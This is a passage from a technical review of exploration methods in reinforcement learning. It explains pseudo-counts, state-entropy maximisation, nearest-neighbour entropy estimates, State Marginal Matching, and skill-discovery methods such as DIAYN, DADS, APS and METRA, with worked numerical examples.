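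To find the pseudo-count of s, the agent notes the probability ρ that the density model gives to s, trains the model on one occurrence of s, and notes the new probability ρ'. It then treats these probabilities as if they came from counting, with N̂ visits to s out of n̂ visits in total:

ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ' = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Solving the two equations gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ')/(ρ' − ρ)

Suppose the agent sees a new image, and training on it raises the image's probability from 0.010 to 0.012. The pseudo-count is 0.010 × 0.988/0.002, or about 5. The agent has never seen this image, but the image resembles familiar ones closely enough to count as about five visits. If the probability had risen from 0.0001 to 0.01, the pseudo-count would be only 0.01.

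Bellemare and colleagues tested the idea on *Freeway*, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and grew roughly in line with the true count. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were much smaller than the true counts and in a different ratio, but the starting position still had the higher one. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a pseudo-count bonus learned within 50 million frames to move through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. The same agent without the bonus explored far less.

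Bellemare and colleagues also linked pseudo-counts to information gain, here a gain in knowledge of how often states occur, not of how the environment works. Under certain assumptions, this gain is never larger than 1/N̂, where N̂ is the pseudo-count. They cite an earlier proof that a bonus limited to a multiple of 1/N, where N is the visit count, can fade too fast to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. They concluded that an agent rewarded for immediate information gain explores too little, and based their bonus on 1/√N̂ instead. After 100 visits, 1/N is 0.01, while 1/√N is still 0.1.

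For the method to work, seeing a state must not lower the probability the density model assigns to it. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes that the model must also learn more and more slowly. If each visit kept changing the probabilities by as much as the last, a state would still look fairly new after a million visits.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a method that takes less computation, which converts each state to a short code and counts how often each code occurs. Two states with the same code then count as one. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) covers another method, which fits the density model to features of the state, so that a visit to one state also counts toward states with similar features. All these methods need a person or an algorithm to decide which states are alike.

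### Maximising state entropy

A count bonus guides an agent while it learns but doesn't specify what its final policy should do. In *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) point out that once the agent has visited every state enough times, the bonus is close to zero everywhere and no longer affects the policy. The agent's stored data may be varied because its policy kept changing, but the final policy might not explore at all.

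In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) gave exploration the explicit goal of finding the policy π whose state visits have the highest entropy, H(d_π). The term d_π(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s, with later steps discounted. This goal differs from maximizing the entropy of the agent's actions, which many standard algorithms already reward. A robot that twitches its joints at random has high action entropy but may never leave its corner.

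An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm cannot maximise state entropy directly, because it needs a fixed reward. The reward for visiting s is its surprisal, −log d_π(s), which changes whenever the policy does. Hazan and colleagues therefore fix the reward for one round at a time:

1. Estimate how often the current collection of policies visits each state.
2. Set the reward for each state to its surprisal under that estimate.
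3. Train a new policy to maximise this reward, using any standard algorithm.
4. Add the new policy to the collection with a small weight, and repeat.

The result is a mixture of policies. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one at random according to the weights and follows it throughout.

Keeping old policies can stop the agent from switching back and forth between regions. Suppose there are two rooms, and the agent spends 80% of its time in the left one and 20% in the right, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. The reward is now 0.32 bits for each visit to the left room and 2.32 for each visit to the right, so the best response is to go right every time. On its own, this new policy has zero entropy, which is worse than before. If it replaced the old policies, the left room would become the rare one and the agent would switch back. But if the agent follows the new policy in 37.5%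 of episodes and the old collection in the rest, it visits each room half the time, and the entropy rises to 1 bit. Lee and colleagues saw the switching in a small grid world, where an agent that didn't average over past policies kept moving between the left and right halves.

If the agent picks one of its policies at random for each episode, its distribution over states is the average of theirs, and the entropy of that distribution is at least the average of their entropies. If it instead averages their action probabilities in every state, the entropy can fall below the average of their entropies, as Hazan and colleagues proved with a small example. In the example, an agent moves left or right twice and ends at one of three places, reaching the middle one by going left then right or right then left. One policy goes left first with probability 2/3. After going left it chooses evenly, and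 after going right it always goes right again. The other policy is the same with left and right swapped. Both policies end at each place a third of the time. An agent that averages their action probabilities ends in the middle only a quarter of the time, and the entropy of its final position falls from 1.585 bits to 1.561.

Hazan and colleagues cite a standard result that a single policy can reproduce any mixture's d(s) by choosing each action in a state as often as the mixture does there. In the two-room example, this policy turns left or right at random. The agent therefore does not strictly need a mixture, but using one is a practical way to find the right visiting frequencies, and it turns the problem into a series of ordinary ones.

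They proved that the procedure comes within any chosen margin of the best possible value. For a smooth objective, the number of rounds does not depend on the number of states. Entropy is not smooth, because −log d(s) grows without limit as d(s) approaches zero. They therefore used a slightly altered entropy, for which the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. The proof assumes that the agent can solve each round's problem almost perfectly and accurately estimate how often it visits each state.

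A mixture of policies can also take a long time to reach the intended distribution of visits. According to *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (2022), later methods therefore trained a single policy. One of them, MEPOL, estimates entropy without a density model and trains the policy directly to increase that estimate.

### Estimating entropy from distances

The agent needs d(s) to calculate −log d(s), but in a continuous state space it almost never visits the same state twice, so it can't estimate d(s) by counting visits to individual states. It can divide the space into cells and count visits to each, but the number of cells grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. Hazan and colleagues tested their method on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose state consists of 29 numbers. They reduced these to seven and divided each into 15 or 16 intervals,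 which still gives about 194 million cells.

The nearest-neighbour estimator, also called the particle estimator, uses distances instead. Take n visited states, each described by q numbers, and let R_i be the distance from state i to its k-th nearest neighbour. A ball of radius R_i around state i contains about k of the n states, so the density there is about k/n divided by the ball's volume. The volume is proportional to R_i^q. Averaging minus the logarithm of the density over all the states gives

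H ≈ (q/n) · Σ log R_i + constant

States far from their neighbours lie in rarely visited regions and add more to the entropy. The constant depends on n, k and q, but not on where the agent goes, so the reward can omit it.

The estimate is easy to calculate by hand for four states at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line, with k = 1 and natural logarithms.

| State | Nearest neighbour | Distance | Log distance |
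|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 2.08 |

The isolated state at 10 gets all the reward. If the agent returns to the area and visits 11, the nearest neighbour of 10 is only 1 away, and the reward for 10 drops to zero. Like a count bonus, this reward falls as the agent revisits an area, even if it never visits the same state twice.

The estimate approaches the true entropy given enough independent samples from a fixed distribution. A learning agent does not meet these conditions because its policy keeps changing and it can compare only a limited number of states at once.

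### Active Pre-Training

Liu and Abbeel developed Active Pre-Training (APT) for agents that learn from images. They suspected that density models of raw pixels were too inaccurate to guide exploration. In their tests on simulated robots, an agent that had pre-trained for five million steps with a count-based bonus did no better than one that learned each task from scratch.

APT works as follows:

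1. The agent acts and stores its transitions in a memory buffer.
2. It draws a random batch of transitions from the buffer.
3. An encoder φ turns each image in the batch into 15 numbers.
4. The agent rewards each transition according to how far φ(s') is from its k nearest neighbours in the batch.
5. It updates its policy on these rewards and repeats.

The reward, with sums over the k nearest neighbours s_j and q = 15, is

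r_int = log(1 + (1/k) · Σ ‖φ(s') − φ(s_j)‖^q)

Adding 1 stops the reward from falling to minus infinity when two states have identical features. Liu and Abbeel also found that averaging over all k neighbours was more stable than using only the k-th. For the four states on a line, with k = 2 and q = 1, the rewards are 0.92, 0.69, 0.92 and 2.25. The isolated state still has the largest reward, but the rewards for the others are now positive too.

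Contrastive learning trains the encoder to produce similar features for two copies of the same image, which differ slightly in position and colour, and different features for other images. The encoder therefore learns to ignore small shifts in position and colour but still distinguish different scenes.

Liu and Abbeel measured how much each part of APT contributed on 26 Atari games, after long pre-training and 100,000 steps with the game's reward. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert human scores 100, APT's median score was 47.5. The score fell to 20.8 when APT used randomly chosen neighbours instead of the nearest ones. A drop is expected because the distance to a random state is a poor measure of how crowded the area around the agent is.

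They identify the changing reward as a remaining difficulty. The reward for the same transition can shrink each time the agent samples it, because nearby states have accumulated and the encoder has changed. This makes the transition's value harder to learn, as also happens with knowledge-based rewards that fade.

### ProtoRL

A random batch also makes the reward noisy. Suppose a newly discovered room accounts for one in every thousand transitions in the buffer. A batch of 512 has about a 60% chance of containing no transitions from that room, in which case a visit to it appears far from anything the agent has seen. If the batch does include one, the same visit may have a close neighbour and receive very little reward.

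*Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) introduces ProtoRL, which groups features into clusters around 512 learned points called prototypes. It picks four stored states for each prototype, 2,048 in total, and rewards the agent for the distance from its new state to the k-th nearest of these. Because every cluster contributes the same number of states, a rarely visited area is about as likely to be represented as a crowded one. Yarats and colleagues confirmed that this gave steadier estimates than random sampling.

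The prototypes also help to train the encoder. A network uses the current image to predict which cluster the next image will belong to. The clustering step assigns the same number of images to every prototype, which prevents the encoder from putting everything in one cluster. Unlike APT, this method trains the encoder on successive images from the agent's experience, which encourages similar features for states that follow one another.

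Yarats and colleagues point out that an agent needs good features to recognise that a state is new, but needs varied data to learn those features. If it has seen only one room, its encoder has not been trained to tell other rooms apart. They therefore train the encoder and the exploration policy together. Only the clustering task updates the encoder, so the agent's reward does not affect the features.

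### State Marginal Matching

Maximum entropy treats every state as equally worth visiting, including those in which a robot has dropped an object on the floor. Lee and colleagues' State Marginal Matching lets a designer specify a target distribution p*(s) instead. The agent tries to make its own distribution of visits, ρ(s), match the target by minimising the KL divergence between them. This is the same as maximising the average of

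r_int = log p*(s) − log ρ(s)

If the target assigns a state a quarter of the visits, the reward for each visit is −1 bit when the agent spends half its time there and +1 bit when it spends only an eighth. When the target is uniform, log p*(s) is the same for every state, so the method maximises state entropy.

The algorithm resembles that of Hazan and colleagues. The agent fits a density model to all the states it has visited, trains a policy on the resulting reward, adds the new states to its memory and repeats. Lee and colleagues describe this as a game in which the policy is trained to reach states the density model rates as unlikely, and the density model is trained to predict which states the policy will visit. If each were trained only against the other's latest version, the two could keep cycling through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Lee and colleagues therefore use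 fictitious play, which trains each against the average of the other's past versions. The final explorer is again a random choice among all the past policies.

Lee and colleagues tested their method in a simulation of a robot arm and a block. Their target distribution gave low probability to states where the block had fallen off the table and favoured states where the arm was close to the block. This is useful information about later tasks, so the agent's exploration was partly guided. They gave the competing methods the same information as an extrinsic reward. Their agent found hidden goals with a success rate 20% higher than that of the next best method. Without averaging over past policies, it did only about as well as ICM, so most of the advantage seems to come from the averaging.

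They also trained a three-fingered robot hand to turn a knob, with the goal of visiting every angle equally often. After training in simulation, the real hand turned the knob further in both directions than hands trained with other methods. When trained on the real robot for about nine hours, their method also reached a wider range of angles than a standard algorithm that rewards varied actions.

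A second version of the method divides the target among several policies, each with its own label z. By the rules of probability, the reward above can be rewritten as

r_int = log p*(s) − log ρ_z(s) + log p(z|s) − log p(z)

where ρ_z(s) is how often policy z visits s. The agent earns more for states that the target favours, that this particular policy rarely visits, and that reveal which policy is acting. The last term favours policies that the agent seldom selects. A classifier estimates p(z|s) by guessing the label from the state. In a house, one policy might cover the upper floor and another the lower, which is easier than having one policy cover both. More policies did help the agent find hidden goals, although less so when it also averaged over past versions of them.

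Laskin and colleagues list State Marginal Matching as competence-based in their benchmark because the labels are skills, but they note that the version without skills is data-based. The categories also overlap mathematically, since state entropy is one of the two terms in the mutual information between states and skills.

### Entropy depends on how the state is described

The main objection to data-based methods is that "covering the state space" has no fixed meaning when states are continuous. Aubret and colleagues define the entropy of a continuous quantity as −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, which is highest when the distribution is uniform. But a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates may be far from uniform in another. If y = g(x) is a new description of x, where g is one-to-one and smooth, then

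H(Y) = H(X) + E[log |g'(X)|]

Changing from metres to centimetres adds the same constant to the entropy whatever the agent does, so the best policy stays the same. Stretching some regions more than others changes which policy is best. Suppose an agent explores a 10-metre corridor, and its encoder stretches the first metre to nine times its length. In the encoder's features, that metre is as long as the other nine together, so an agent that maximises the entropy of these features will spend half its time there.

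The same effect appears in the nearest-neighbour example. Stretching the line tenfold between 0 and 2, and leaving the rest unchanged, puts the four states at 0, 10, 20 and 28. Their log distances are now 2.30, 2.30, 2.08 and 2.08. The state that used to earn all the reward is now tied for the lowest reward, although the agent has visited the same places.

*APS* (2021) states that APT maximises the entropy of the learned features, not of the state itself. The estimator's guarantee also applies to the features. If an encoder gives two rooms the same features, visiting the second room adds nothing to the entropy, and the coverage does not help with a later task that depends on telling the rooms apart. Conversely, an encoder that keeps an on-screen clock could reward an agent for standing still, because the clock makes every image different.

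Contrastive learning complicates the problem because it pushes features apart by design. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2023) proved in *Behavior Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that, with enough examples, minimising a contrastive loss also maximises an estimate of the entropy of the features. A change in the encoder could therefore raise the measured entropy even if the agent behaves as before. APT divides its reward by a running average, which removes a general increase in the reward but doesn't correct for a change in which states appear far apart.

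Liu and Abbeel tested whether the entropy reward changes behaviour as well. They compared APT on *Ms. Pac-Man* with a version that kept the contrastive encoder but rewarded the agent only for staying alive. They measured coverage by counting the distinct states of the game's memory that each agent reached, which does not depend on the encoder. The agent with the entropy reward reached nearly 27 times as many. This was only one game, but it shows that the reward can increase coverage.

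Another reply is that the features need not be very good. When Liu and Abbeel replaced APT's encoder with a random one that never changed, the median Atari score fell from 47.5 to 33.2, but the same underlying algorithm scored only 26.8 without pre-training. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* also cites work from 2021 in which random features were enough to learn exploration from images. A random network usually gives similar outputs for similar images, so distances between its features still carry some information. But the roughly 30% drop in APT's score suggests that the choice of features matters a good deal.

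Researchers can also choose the features to suit the environment. For Ant, Hazan and colleagues used the robot's horizontal position for two of their seven features and random combinations of the rest of the state for the other five. This ensured that reaching a new place counted as novel, but someone had to know that position was important. Learned features require less of this knowledge, but still some. Srinivas and Abbeel explained that an encoder that learns features ignores whatever its designer trains it to ignore, and works better when the designer can specify this more accurately. Training with altered colours teaches the encoder to ignore colour differences, which is sensible for a walking robot but could be a poor choice if a later task depends on telling a red button from a slightly darker one.

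Laskin and colleagues found that most methods in their benchmark lost 20–50% of their performance when they learned from images instead of exact positions and speeds. This supports the view that representation is a serious weakness, but knowledge-based and competence-based methods lost performance too. The figure also does not isolate the effect on exploration, because an agent that learns from images has to learn how to act from them as well.

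State Marginal Matching addresses the mathematical objection most directly. Stretching a region lowers the target density p*(s) and the policy's state density ρ(s) there by the same factor, so the difference between their logarithms stays the same. The best policy therefore doesn't depend on the coordinates, provided the designer converts the target along with the state. Maximising plain entropy is equivalent to choosing a uniform target in whatever coordinates the encoder produces. The designer still has to choose the target, which is easy for a knob's angle but much harder for camera images.

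## Competence-based methods reward skills whose outcomes can be told apart

Competence-based methods treat the ability to reach outcomes on request as the purpose of exploration. An agent that has visited every room of a house may still lack this ability if it cannot return to a given room when asked. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) gives several reasons to learn skills before there is a task. An agent can reach a distant reward in fewer decisions if it chooses among skills that each last many actions, instead of choosing every action separately. When a task needs people to judge how well the agent did, an agent that already has skills may need fewer judgements. Learned skills also partly show which tasks are possible in an unfamiliar environment, which is otherwise hard to know.

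### Progress on self-set goals

In their 2007 typology, Oudeyer and Kaplan measured competence by how close the agent came to a goal it had set itself. A robot arm might choose a point in space, try to put its hand there, and record the remaining distance. If small distances earned the reward, the arm could choose the same easy point forever, and if large ones did, it could keep choosing points it can't reach. One of their proposals therefore rewarded progress, the fall in this distance since earlier attempts at the same goal. If the hand missed by 10 cm at first and by 4 cm after practice, the reward is proportional to the 6 cm improvement. This applies Schmidhuber's learning progress to what the agent can reach instead of what it can predict, so mastered and unreachable points earn nothing.

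Some later methods take their goals from states the agent has already visited and train one policy to reach any of them. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes this as skill discovery in which every state is its own skill. The paper favors a handful of skills, because an agent that later searches for a reward by trying its skills has far fewer to try.

### Empowerment

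Empowerment, the largest mutual information the agent can create between its actions and a later state, measures control without reference to any particular goal:

empowerment(s) = max I(a; s'|s)

The maximum is over how often the agent takes each action in s. Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions. On open floor, the four moves lead to four different squares, so the empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave the agent where it is, so there are only three distinct outcomes and the empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. A dead end has two outcomes, which gives 1 bit. An agent rewarded for empowerment moves to open floor and avoids dead ends, whether or not it has seen them before.

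One step is usually too short to show what an agent can do, so the classical definition uses sequences of actions and the state at the end. One problem is the number of sequences, which exceeds a million for ten moves on the grid. Another, as Campos and colleagues explain, is that the agent commits to a sequence at the start and follows it regardless of what it observes, so a walking robot could not correct a stumble. Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), a method from 2016, replaced the sequence of actions with a skill z. The policy takes both z and the current state as input, so the agent can react to events while carrying out the same skill.

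The agent also has to learn what it can control. Campos and colleagues note that it should head for the states where it will have the most control after learning, which may not be those where it has the most control now. This difference between current and eventual control causes many of the difficulties with skill discovery.

### Mutual information between skills and states

Skill discovery usually maximises I(s;z), the mutual information between the skill and the states the agent visits while using it. Mutual information is the average of

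log [p(s,z) / (p(s)·p(z))]

over skills and the states they reach. The joint probability p(s,z) can be written as p(s)·p(z|s) or as p(z)·p(s|z). The first cancels p(s) and the second cancels p(z), which gives two forms of the same quantity:

I(s;z) = H(z) − H(z|s) = H(s) − H(s|z)

The first form is high when the agent uses a variety of skills and an observer can identify the skill from the state. The second is high when outcomes vary overall but hold little surprise for an observer who knows the skill.

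Suppose a house has eight rooms and an agent has four equally likely skills, each of which divides the agent's time evenly between two rooms that no other skill visits. The first form, H(z) − H(z|s), gives 2 − 0 = 2 bits, because the skill is certain once the room is known. The second form, H(s) − H(s|z), gives 3 − 1 = 2 bits, because two rooms remain equally likely once the skill is known.

The first form requires the agent to estimate p(z|s), which means choosing among a few labels after seeing a state, and neural networks are good at this. The second requires the probabilities of states, which are much harder to estimate when states are images.

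The agent doesn't know the true p(z|s), so it trains a network q(z|s), called the discriminator, to guess the skill. On average,

log p(z|s) = log q(z|s) + KL(p(z|s)‖q(z|s))

The KL divergence is never negative, so leaving it out can only make the estimate too low:

I(s;z) ≥ H(z) + E[log q(z|s)]

This is the variational lower bound. Suppose the four skills visit separate rooms, but a half-trained discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of only 1/2. The bound is then 2 − 1 = 1 bit, while the true mutual information is 2 bits. Training the discriminator closes this gap, while training the policy changes the mutual information itself. The same argument gives the lower bound H(s) + E[log q(s|z)] for the second form, where the network q predicts states from skills.

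### DIAYN

Eysenbach and colleagues' method, DIAYN (short for the title of their paper), turns the first bound into a reward:

1. At the start of an episode, the agent draws a skill z at random, with every skill equally likely, and keeps it until the end.
2. The policy chooses actions from the current state and z.
3. The discriminator sees each state the agent visits and gives every skill a probability.
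4. The agent receives r_int = log q(z|s) − log p(z).
5. The policy trains to increase this reward, and the discriminator trains to name the skill more accurately.

With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 1/4 and −log₂ p(z) is 2 bits. If the discriminator is guessing, q(z|s) is also 1/4 and the reward is 0. The reward is 1 bit if the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 1/2, and 2 bits if it is certain of the correct skill. If the discriminator is confidently wrong, the reward is negative.

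The term −log p(z) is a constant, but it gives the agent a reason to stay alive, because it makes the reward positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance. Without it, no reward could be above zero, and the agent would do best by ending the episode as soon as it could, perhaps by falling over. The policy and the discriminator both do better when skills are easy to tell apart, so training avoids much of the instability that arises when two networks are trained against each other.

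DIAYN differs from VIC in three main ways. Its discriminator uses every state, while VIC's uses only the last one. DIAYN also keeps p(z) fixed. VIC learned p(z) and came to sample mostly the skills that were already distinct, so the others received no training. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, VIC soon used only a handful of skills. Finally, DIAYN adds a reward for acting randomly within each skill, which Eysenbach and colleagues relied on to spread the skills out. A skill with random actions can remain recognisable only if it stays well away from the states of other skills, where a random action could make it hard to tell from them.

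With no task reward, Half-Cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at several speeds, to flip, and to fall over. The four-legged Ant learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, though never in a straight line. The skills can overlap for a while. Agents that started in a narrow hallway all learned to leave it and spread out in the room beyond, because the later rewards made up for the low rewards in the early steps, when the skills could not be told apart.

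Eysenbach and colleagues used the skills in three ways. They picked the skill that scored best on a task and fine-tuned it, they trained a second policy to choose which skill to run next, and they used the discriminator to find the skill most likely to have produced an expert's movements. Half-Cheetah could use this last method to imitate an expert standing upright, flipping and landing on its face, but not one doing a handstand, because none of its skills came close enough.

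### Skills that barely move

Since H(z|s) cannot be negative, I(s;z) cannot exceed H(z), which is log N for N equally likely skills. Four skills can therefore receive at most 2 bits of reward per step, and they can reach that maximum even if their states are close together. Suppose a robot arm's four skills hold its hand one, two, three and four millimetres above a table. If the discriminator sees exact positions, it can learn to identify the skill with certainty, and the arm receives the maximum reward at every step. Moving the hand to four far corners of the workspace would not increase the reward.

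*Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two sets of four skills in a maze. Each skill in the first set stays on a single square, while each skill in the second divides its time between two squares of its own. The second set covers twice as much of the maze, but both sets score 2 bits. The wider coverage raises H(s) from 2 bits to 3, but it also raises H(s|z) from 0 to 1, which cancels the gain.

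Eysenbach and colleagues state in the DIAYN paper that the unique optimum on a grid is to divide all the squares evenly among the skills. They prove only that this division is one optimum, and the maze example shows that there are others if the agent gets no reward for random actions. That reward encourages exploration fairly indirectly, by favouring larger territories, since a skill confined to one square has few actions it can safely take.

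Mutual information also doesn't measure distance, as Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) point out in *METRA*. The main mathematical objection to data-based methods is that stretching part of the state space changes the state entropy H(s). Stretching changes H(s|z) by the same amount, so the mutual information, which is the difference between the two, stays the same. A competence-based agent's objective therefore doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but for the same reason it doesn't reward the agent more for making its skills a metre apart instead of a millimetre.

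The maximum reward rises with the number of skills. With a hundred skills it is 6.6 bits, which the agent can reach only if its skills occupy at least a hundred different states, but the reward discourages it from searching for those states. Campos and colleagues analysed an agent that perfectly estimates the distributions its behaviour produces. With N skills, this agent can receive a reward of up to log N in a familiar state, but it receives 0 in a state it has never seen, because it has not yet associated that state with any skill. An agent with four skills can therefore lose up to 2 bits of reward per step by leaving a familiar corner to explore a new room.

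They confirmed this in a maze of rooms joined by narrow openings. Algorithms based on either form of the objective divided the first room among their skills, most of which never left it and reached no further than a policy with random weights. In a corridor, moving the starting position from the centre to the left end produced completely different skills, although the agent could still reach every part of the corridor. Their version of DIAYN left out the reward for random actions, so the test was somewhat unfair to the original. But Park and colleagues later tested DIAYN on simulated robots, and it again covered little ground.

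### DADS and APS use the second form

The second form, H(s) − H(s|z), contains state entropy explicitly. In the text of the benchmark paper, Laskin and colleagues mistakenly attribute this form to DIAYN and the first to APS, but the rewards they list for the two methods are correct.

Dynamics-Aware Discovery of Skills (DADS), which Sharma, Gu and colleagues introduced in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2019), applies the second form to single steps:

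I(s';z|s) = H(s'|s) − H(s'|s,z)

Because the current state s is given, the agent has to distinguish its skills by the changes they make, not by where they take place. Walking north can be recognised as the same skill anywhere on the floor. A network called the skill dynamics, q(s'|s,z), predicts the next state from the current one and the skill. The agent compares its prediction for the active skill with the average prediction over L randomly drawn skills:

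r_int = log q(s'|s,z) − log [(1/L) · Σ q(s'|s,z_i)]

Suppose there are four skills, each counted once in the average. If the network gives the observed move a probability of 0.8 under the active skill and 0 under the others, the average is 0.2 and the reward is log₂(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits. If it gives the move the same probability under every skill, the reward is zero. The reward is highest for moves that are predictable under the current skill and unlikely under the others.

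Rewarding predictability changes what the agent learns. Half-Cheetah learned to flip with DIAYN, but the DADS objective discourages flips because the landing is hard to predict. With DADS, Ant rarely turned over, and its path varied much less across repeated runs of the same skill than with DIAYN.

The agent can also use the skill dynamics to plan for a new task without further training. It simulates many sequences of skills, scores each predicted path with the task's reward, runs the first skill of the best sequence for several steps, and plans again. In walking Ant to a goal, this beat a strong model-based method that planned with single actions, even when that method had trained on the test goal. Sharma and colleagues also trained a separate policy to choose among skills. It could steer Ant with skills from DADS but not with skills from DIAYN, which varied too much in their outcomes to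 be chained together.

For these comparisons, both methods distinguished skills by Ant's horizontal position alone. This made the skills more useful for navigation, but it required people to decide in advance which part of the state mattered. The DADS reward is also only approximate, because it treats every skill as equally likely in the current state. If only one skill ever enters a room, being in that room already identifies the skill, so the next move adds no information, but the formula may still give 2 bits. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adapted DADS to learn from less experience and evaluated it on D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot.

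*APS* estimates the two entropies separately. For H(s) it uses APT's reward. For −H(s|z) it uses the agreement between the state's features and the skill, both of which are vectors of length 1:

r_int = r_APT + φ(s)ᵀz

The product φ(s)ᵀz is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Unlike under DIAYN's reward, an agent whose skills are already distinct can still earn more by going somewhere new. The method loses some mathematical rigour because the nearest-neighbour estimate is not a lower bound on H(s), so the sum is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on mutual information. Contrastive Intrinsic Control, a later method, also adds an exploration bonus to a skill objective.

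In APS, a skill can also stand for a task. If the extrinsic reward is close to φ(s)ᵀw for some vector w, the agent can collect a little rewarded experience, find w by linear regression, and use the skill z = w. It doesn't have to relearn action values, because it has already learned successor features, the discounted sum of features it expects after each action. Multiplying that sum by w gives the action's value.

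An earlier method, VISR, could also identify tasks, but it used the first form and so had no reward for coverage. On the 26 Atari games from the previous section, APS had a median score of 58.8, compared with 47.5 for APT and 31.9 for VISR with the same fine-tuning. A small grid world helps explain the difference. When the agent had to find one key before reaching the goal, VISR did better than APT, presumably because it could identify the task quickly. With two keys, exploration mattered more and APT did better.

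### Other ways to spread skills out

Campos and colleagues kept the mutual-information objective but separated exploration from skill learning. Their method, Explore, Discover and Learn, has three stages. It first collects states from across the environment, then trains a network to divide them among the skills, and finally trains the policy to reach the states assigned to each skill. The reward in the last stage, log q(s|z), stays fixed while the policy learns, so states no longer earn a higher reward just because the agent already visits them.

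In a simple maze, State Marginal Matching worked well enough for the first stage, and the resulting skills covered the whole maze. It failed to explore effectively in the maze with narrow openings, so Campos and colleagues used an oracle that supplied states from every room. Even then, the policy needed a special technique to avoid getting stuck behind walls between it and its target. Separating the stages solves the problem with the skill reward but leaves the agent dependent on another method of exploration.

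Other methods expand from what the agent can already do. In UPSIDE, which Kamienny, Tarbouriech and colleagues describe in *Direct then Diffuse* (2021), each skill first takes the agent to a particular region and then spreads out locally. New skills begin where old ones end, so the skills form a growing tree. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) selects the skill that ends nearest to unexplored territory and trains poorly distinguished skills to move towards the same area. If most skills are already distinct, it adds new ones to train in this way.

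Le Tolguenec and colleagues changed the objective itself. Their method, LEADS, estimates how likely each skill is to reach each state. For each skill, it then picks a target state that the skill can reach but that earlier policies and other current skills rarely reach. They acknowledge that choosing targets this way gives up the guarantee of maximising a lower bound on mutual information.

### METRA rewards distance

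Another solution is to reward skills for ending up far apart. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2019) trained agents to attempt the furthest goals they could reach. The resulting skills travelled further than DIAYN's, although according to the paper, this measure particularly suits its method.

Park and colleagues developed the idea into METRA. Mutual information is the KL divergence between p(s,z) and p(s)·p(z), which is what the distribution would be if skills had no effect on states. METRA replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which can be pictured as the work needed to turn one pile of sand into another, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by how far it has to move. If two piles don't overlap, the KL divergence is infinite however far apart they are, while the Wasserstein distance grows with the distance between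 them.

Some competence-based methods need a measure of distance between states. Distances between raw images mean little, since a shadow can change more pixels than a step forward does. Park and colleagues instead use temporal distance, the minimum number of steps an agent needs to get from one state to the other, which depends on how the environment works rather than how the agent observes it.

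The agent learns features φ(s) and a policy together, to maximise the sum over an episode of

r_int = (φ(s') − φ(s))ᵀz

subject to the condition that one step never moves the features by more than 1. Suppose the skill is the direction z = (1, 0), and a step moves the features by (0.6, 0.8). The reward is 0.6, the part of the movement that lies along z. When the rewards for an episode are added together, the intermediate states cancel and leave (φ(s_T) − φ(s_0))ᵀz, where s_0 and s_T are the first and last states. In 200 steps the total can reach 200, but only if the agent keeps going in its assigned direction. A robot that holds a distinctive pose gets nothing after reaching it.

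The condition on φ ensures that two states are no further apart in the features than the number of steps between them. It also determines what the features represent. A four-legged robot may be able to move between any two leg positions in a few dozen steps, while crossing a large floor takes hundreds. If φ has only two dimensions, the objective is highest when they represent the robot's position on the floor. Park and colleagues compare this to principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which they vary most.

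The agent can also use the features to reach a goal g without more training, by choosing the skill that points from φ(s) towards φ(g). In tests against eleven earlier methods, only METRA discovered varied ways for a simulated quadruped and humanoid to move around when learning from camera images. The floor was coloured so that the images showed where the robot was.

METRA favours skills that cover long distances, measured in steps, which won't suit every task. If a switch can be flipped either way in one step, its two positions are only one step apart, however important the switch is, and φ is unlikely to represent it when few dimensions are available. Park and colleagues also note that their features treat the distance between two states as the same in both directions, which is wrong for a one-way door or a fall from a ledge. They add that the method is limited to behaviour that moves in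 a straight line through the features, and that they did not test it on Atari games or in environments whose rules change over time.

### Whether mutual information was the problem

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, argue that METRA's success does not require giving up mutual information. They begin with how METRA trains its features. The theory limits the movement of φ at every step, but the program limits only the average squared movement. In their experiment with Ant, this average settled at 0.988, while individual steps varied considerably. They then show that training φ in this way approximately maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions. Writing Δφ for φ(s') − φ(s), the bound is

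I(s,s';z) ≥ E[Δφᵀz] − E[log E_z'[exp(Δφᵀz')]]

The first term is high when movements match the skill that produced them. The second term subtracts a penalty when those movements also match random skills z'. When Zheng and colleagues trained METRA's features directly on this bound, Ant covered as much ground as before.

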